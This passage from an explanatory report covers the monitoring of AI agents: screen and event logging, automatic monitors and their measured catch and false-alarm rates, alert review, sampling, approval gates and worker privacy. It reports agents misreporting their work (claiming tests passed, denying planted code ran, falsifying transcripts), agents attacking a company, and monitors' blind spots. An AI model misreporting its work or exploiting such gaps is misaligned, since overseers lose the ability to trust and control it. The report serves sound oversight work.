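           agent's pointer on the Send button
```

A recording of the mail window could connect records that are otherwise hard to match. It would show the click at (1184, 92) landing on the Send button, and the message's address and attachment at that moment. It could also show an error the agent ignored, or the owner's pointer moving in the same window. But a recording of the full screen would show only the letter, and no recording would show the invoice's hidden text.

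Screen recordings take up far more space than other logs. At 2 megabits per second, a plausible rate for a screen that changes little, one hour of video takes 0.9 gigabytes, and a month of 22 eight-hour days takes about 158 gigabytes. Saving one 300-kilobyte screenshot for each of 1,000 actions a day takes 6.6 gigabytes a month. Logging the same actions as text, at one kilobyte each, takes 22 megabytes. But screenshots can miss what happens between actions, such as a warning that appears and disappears.

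Privacy is a more serious objection. A recording of the agent's work also captures customers' names, bank details and any message that pops up in the window. If it covers the full screen, it captures the owner's letter too. OpenAI's Codex has a feature that takes screenshots to remember what the user has been doing, and OpenAI's *Chronicle* warns that these images may contain sensitive information and that other programs can read them. The recording could expose more secrets to an agent or an intruder than the files it was meant to protect.

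Recording events instead of images reduces this problem but does not remove it. OpenAI's Computer History, a feature of ChatGPT on the Mac, takes no screenshots and stores its temporary event files for up to 48 hours, according to IT Brief Australia. It uses the Mac's accessibility features to record clicks, typed text and app switches. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* reports that forensic researchers counted about 3,500 events in two hours of normal use. ChatGPT turns these events into summaries, which remain on the Mac as unencrypted text until the user deletes them. OpenAI designed the feature to give ChatGPT context about the user, so an investigator could not rely on it to record everything an agent does. The detailed events would also be gone a week after the email.

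A firm could limit the private material by recording only the agent's window, saving images just before and after actions such as sending an email, and deleting them after a few months. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions from a separate machine, computes its hash chain from hashes of the private content instead of the content itself, so it can erase the content later without breaking the chain. If the firm stored screenshots this way and then deleted them, an auditor could still confirm that an image had existed at 15:20 and that nobody had altered its log entry, but could no longer see the address on the screen.

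## Automatic monitoring and the review of alerts

An email gateway could have logged the supplier list being sent to an unfamiliar address at 15:20, but if nobody had read the log, the firm would still have learned of it a week later. A monitoring program can read such records as they arrive and flag the few that need a person's attention.

### From a record to a finding

For the supplier list, a monitor would work roughly as follows:

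1. Collect. The monitor gathers the agent's transcript, the operating system's events and any log from the email gateway.
2. Attribute. It works out which events belong to the agent. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, made this easy by running each agent session in its own container and recording every process inside. When they checked 30 sessions, no event had ended up in the wrong session's log. Their method does not cover agents built into desktop apps, where a monitor has to rely on weaker evidence.
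3. Compare. The owner asked the agent to send October's invoices to the accountant. An email to someone else with a different attachment does not fit that request.
4. Score. The monitor rates how suspicious the email is.
5. Alert. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the monitor notifies somebody or blocks the email.
6. Review. A person decides whether the owner wanted the email sent.

A lower threshold catches more unwanted actions but also produces more false alarms.

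### Fixed rules

A fixed rule describes actions to flag, such as sending an attachment to an address the firm has never used. Claude Code's auto mode uses such rules to check the agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than twenty default rules against actions such as sending internal data outside the company, deleting cloud storage in bulk and turning off logging. Codex has a similar reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it blocks attempts to find passwords or other credentials, as well as destructive actions that risk irreversible damage.

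Both products use a language model to apply the rules, which makes the rules harder to bypass by accident. For example, if an agent writes a command into a file and then runs the file, Claude Code's monitor is supposed to evaluate the command in the file.

Simpler rules can fail badly on agents. King and colleagues tested the standard rules of Falco, a security program for Linux, on their collection of 4,047 agent sessions. Falco scored a randomly chosen bad session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its rules were written for servers, which usually do the same few things all day, but a coding agent starts shells and contacts new addresses as part of its ordinary work.

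### Departures from usual behaviour

A monitor can also learn what an agent normally does. If an agent has emailed only the accountant for six months, its first email to anyone else stands out, even if no rule forbids it. This method needs a record of similar past activity, so it works poorly for a new agent or an unusual task.

Unwanted work may not look unusual. In King and colleagues' collection, typical bad and harmless sessions were similar even on the system measurements that best separated the two groups. The groups differed mainly in their most extreme sessions. A monitor that flags bursts of file changes or network connections would therefore miss many attacks.

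An agent's normal behaviour can also change when its software does. One of the team's detectors, trained on Claude Code sessions, scored only 66% on a different agent. It relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates and the other agent often did not. An ordinary update to an agent could make a monitor less accurate in the same way. The team's detectors were also trained on labelled examples of good and bad sessions, which a firm monitoring its own agent would rarely have.

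### What the agent reported and what the system recorded

After a task, an agent usually writes a short report for the user. A monitor can compare this report with the system's record, but it cannot treat every omission as suspicious. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 coding sessions by real developers and found that reports referred to about 9% of the agent's actions on average. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Reports were almost as incomplete in sessions where the developer did not later have to correct the work.

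A claim with no matching action is more informative. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, it reported sending changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command.

Agents can also deny things that happened. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests with a planted file that could run in place of a legitimate program component. In three of the 13 final reports that mentioned the problem, the agent denied that the planted code had run. Independent logs recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times in those sessions.

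The comparison can be no more reliable than the system's record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes placing a recorder in front of each program the agent uses to create an outside record like the one Dai and colleagues used. That record could show, for example, that an agent reported writing to one file but wrote to another, but not why it did so.

Monitoring also requires judging whether an agent's claim matches its actions, and language models may accept too many claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's judgments of 99 claims with a human reader's. The model classified 67% of the claims as supported by the log, and the human classified 36% that way. Because of this disagreement, the researchers drew no conclusion about how often agents' claims are false.

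Some actions never appear in the agent's transcript. In one attack that King and colleagues tested, a tampered connector secretly read a password file and copied its contents to a log. Detectors using only the transcript and the list of available tools scored 59% on average, barely better than guessing, while those using the operating system's events scored 98%. System events were the weaker evidence when an attack only changed text that the agent read or wrote, and most detectors did best with both kinds of evidence.

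### How accurate monitors are

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents the most relevant test for computer use. It includes 2,264 actions by agents on websites and in desktop apps. Human annotators judged 1,000 of them misaligned because the agent had followed a planted instruction, caused harm by mistake or done something irrelevant to the task.

The team's monitor, DeAction, receives the user's request, a summary of earlier steps, the current screenshot and the agent's proposed action. A quick check approves actions that clearly fit the request. For the rest, a language model looks for planted instructions on the screen and predicts what each action would do.

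In its best configuration, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were misaligned, which implies false alarms on about 7% of harmless actions. The researchers also adapted two methods from 2025. With one language model, one of these methods caught 96% of misaligned actions but also flagged about 81% of harmless ones, which would make it useless in practice. DeAction was best at detecting planted instructions and had more trouble with agents' own mistakes, some of which the researchers had induced because they were too rare to collect otherwise.

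Anthropic tested Claude Code's monitor on coding work. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

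The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence it. It also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read. If the agent deletes a file, the monitor may be unable to tell whether the agent found the file's name in a document or made it up.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that compared the monitor with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers were not working on their own projects, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

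Ambiguous requests are much harder to monitor. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which permitted and forbidden targets were deliberately similar. The monitor missed 81% of the forbidden actions and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. Some actions never reached the monitor because Claude Code automatically allows edits inside the project folder. Of the forbidden actions that normally go to the monitor, it still missed 70%.

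*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer that OpenAI introduced in April 2026, a separate agent that decides whether to allow actions that would cross the limits of Codex's sandbox. According to figures relayed by Daniel Vaughan (2026), the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections, and approved 99.1% of the requests it received. The approval rate does not measure how many of the reviewer's refusals were mistakes.

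| Monitor and test | Unwanted actions caught | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeAction, computer use | 76.8% | About 7% |
| Claude Code's monitor, real actions | 83% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's monitor, planted dangerous commands | 89% | Not measured |
| Claude Code's monitor, ambiguous tasks | 19% | 19.8% |
| Codex's reviewer, overeager actions | 90.3% | Not given |

The tests differ too much to rank the products by these figures. The two results for Claude Code's monitor, on real and ambiguous tasks, show how much accuracy depends on the choice of cases. A firm considering a monitor should test it on its own agents' work.

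### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose a firm's agents carry out 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are unwanted. A monitor catches 95% of unwanted actions and raises false alarms on 2% of the others:

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8
- Total: about 209 alerts, of which 4.5% are real

The security team would spend seven hours a day reviewing alerts if each one took two minutes. Someone who has just dismissed twenty false alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one too.

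The false-alarm rate matters so much because almost all the actions are harmless. Catching every unwanted action would add only one real alert every two days. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

With the same 10 unwanted actions, DeAction's measured rates would give about 690 alerts a day, of which 1.1% would be correct. The rates for Claude Code's monitor on real actions would give about 48 alerts a day, of which 17% would be correct. These estimates are rough because neither team tested its monitor on this firm's work.

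Claude Code's monitor keeps its false-alarm rate low by checking actions in two stages. A fast check flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check then reviews every flagged action, which reduces the rate to 0.4%. The second stage also raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

A firm can also group alerts. If an agent repeats the same harmless action 50 times in a session, the reviewer needs only one alert.

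### Live watching and later review

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent live, and most never actively followed its reasoning. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and most of all into reviewing the result.

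The developers who did notice trouble during a run often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or conversation, which suggested that the agent had gone wrong. Correcting the agent at that point was difficult, and one developer found it better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

How carefully the developers reviewed the result depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

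Many reviewers took shortcuts, either checking the agent's plan and assuming the agent had followed it, or treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's results are a reason for caution about both. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, and the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Developers were no more likely to later correct sessions where the agent had departed from its plan, so doing so was not in itself a sign of poor work. But a reviewer has to look at the log to find out what the agent did.

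The interviews cannot show how common these habits are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, who recruited many participants through personal contacts. The developers also tended to give agents small tasks, which made it less necessary to watch them work. Someone whose agent works on accounts all afternoon might need to check on it more often, and would have no test suite to run afterwards.

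Later review can become a major investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some activity was missing from these records, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

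### Reviewing a sample of sessions

A firm that cannot review every session may pick some at random. Suppose its agents complete 200 sessions in a week, 4 of them contain an unwanted action, and a reviewer reads 20. The chance that all 20 are harmless is:

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65

The sample therefore has about a 35% chance of including at least one bad session. The reviewer would have to read 87 sessions to raise this chance to 90%.

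Even then, the reviewer might not recognise the problem. If they recognise it in half of the bad sessions they read, the chance of identifying at least one in a sample of 20 falls to about 19%.

Reviewing the sessions that a monitor scores highest can improve the odds of finding a bad one. If each bad session has a 50% chance of being among the 20 highest-scoring sessions, independently of the others, the chance of including at least one rises to 94%. The reviewer should still read a few sessions at random, because otherwise nobody would discover the kinds of unwanted action that the monitor consistently scores too low.

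### Which stage to improve

Suppose the four stages of detecting an unwanted action succeed with probabilities of 0.95 (trace), 0.8 (flag), 0.5 (notice) and 0.7 (understand), each given that the earlier stages succeeded. The overall probability of detection is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.266, or about 27%.

| Stage | Assumed chance | Overall chance if this stage improves by 0.05 | Overall chance if this stage never fails |
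|---|---|---|---|
| The action leaves a trace | 0.95 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Something flags it | 0.80 | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| Somebody notices | 0.50 | 29.3% | 53.2% |
| That person understands it | 0.70 | 28.5% | 38.0% |

Improving the weakest stage raises the overall chance of detection the most. Ensuring that somebody sees every alert would double that chance, while perfect logs would add little more than one percentage point.

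The stages also affect each other. If the firm makes its monitor more sensitive and it flags 95% of traces instead of 80%, the extra false alarms might reduce the chance that somebody notices a real alert from 50% to 40%. The overall chance would then fall to 25%, even though the monitor catches more.

A monitor that blocks actions automatically does not depend on anyone noticing. With these figures, it would stop 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of unwanted actions if it received the trace before the action took effect. It would also block some actions the user wanted.

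### Actions that need approval first

An alert is useful only if someone can still prevent or limit the harm. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's internal monitor for its coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends. That would be soon enough to restore a renamed file, but it could be too late to stop an email, which an agent can send in a second. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

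A late alert can still be valuable. Nobody could have recalled the supplier list at 15:50, but the owner could have warned the suppliers days before the false payment requests arrived. The right check therefore depends on whether someone can undo the action and how soon the harm follows:

| Action | What someone can do afterwards | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming or moving a file | Restore it, if a log has the old name and place | Later review |
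| Changing a supplier's bank details | Restore the old number, but only before the next payment | Approval, or an alert that holds payments to that supplier |
| Deleting a file that has no backup | Usually nothing | Approval |
| Emailing a confidential file to a new address | Warn the people affected | Approval |
| Making a payment | Ask the bank to recover it, which may fail | Approval |
| Turning off logging | Turn it back on, but the missing records are lost | Approval |

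Irreversible actions may be rare enough to make requiring approval for each one practical. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions, 0.3% of actions, or about one for every five sessions, matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. The list did not include emails or payments, so an office agent might need approval more often.

Approval also works better when requests are rare. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents. This may be because people think harder about one meaningful decision than about dozens of small ones, though plans also differ from permission requests in many other ways. A request to approve an email should therefore show the recipient and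 the attachment, not just ask whether the agent may use the mail program.

Automatic checks are replacing many requests for user approval. Anthropic made its monitor the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. When the monitor blocks an action, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. With fewer prompts, a user doing something else may now hear nothing from the agent until it finishes.

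People still make some decisions. Anthropic designed the monitor never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and advises users to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. In Codex, the user must approve each app before the agent can operate it through computer use. That approval applies to the whole app, so approving a mail program would not stop the agent from emailing the wrong file.

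Checking actions before they happen slows the agent down. In live tests, DeAction accounted for 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step. A user watching the screen might find this delay irritating, but someone doing other work while the agent runs in the background would probably not notice it. For an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeAction reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 60% to 6%, while success on ordinary tasks fell only from 42.9% to 40.7%.

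### Workers' privacy

Monitoring an agent at work often means monitoring the employee too. When the two share an account, the system's records may not distinguish them, so a firm that collects every file the agent opens also collects those the employee opens. The agent's transcript contains whatever the employee typed, which might include a question about their health or a complaint about a manager.

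Companies are gaining broader tools for monitoring agents. Microsoft said that security teams would be able to use Defender to examine an agent's file access and network use, and to write their own alert rules. It also said Defender would be able to block a coding agent while it was running. These features can stop a data leak, but a rule meant for agents could also trigger an alert when an employee opens the same files.

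False alarms make reviewing alerts more intrusive. In the earlier example, about 200 of the 209 daily alerts concerned harmless actions. A reviewer who opened the full record for every alert would read about 200 pieces of ordinary work a day to find nine or ten real problems. A monitor with fewer false alarms therefore protects privacy as well as saving time.

A firm can also collect less data. Some of King and colleagues' detectors used only counts and similar measurements, such as how many files a session had opened, without the files' names or contents. On kinds of attack that were not in the training data, the best of these detectors scored 87%, while a language model that read a text summary of the system's record scored 92%. The detectors differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of collecting less data. Still, the results suggest that a firm could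 screen sessions using counts and open the detailed record only when a session's score is high.

Giving the agent its own account would help more, because the firm could then monitor that account instead of the employee's. The firm should also tell employees what it records, limit who can read the records, and delete them after a fixed period. For its safety analysis, Anthropic used real sessions only from account holders who had agreed to such use of their data. An employee can't refuse as easily, since the employer usually owns the computer and decides which agents to allow on it.

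Employees can also benefit from these records. If an agent deletes a customer's file under an employee's name, the agent's transcript may be the only evidence that the employee did not do it. A firm that keeps these records should let employees see their own agents' transcripts, particularly before it disciplines anyone.
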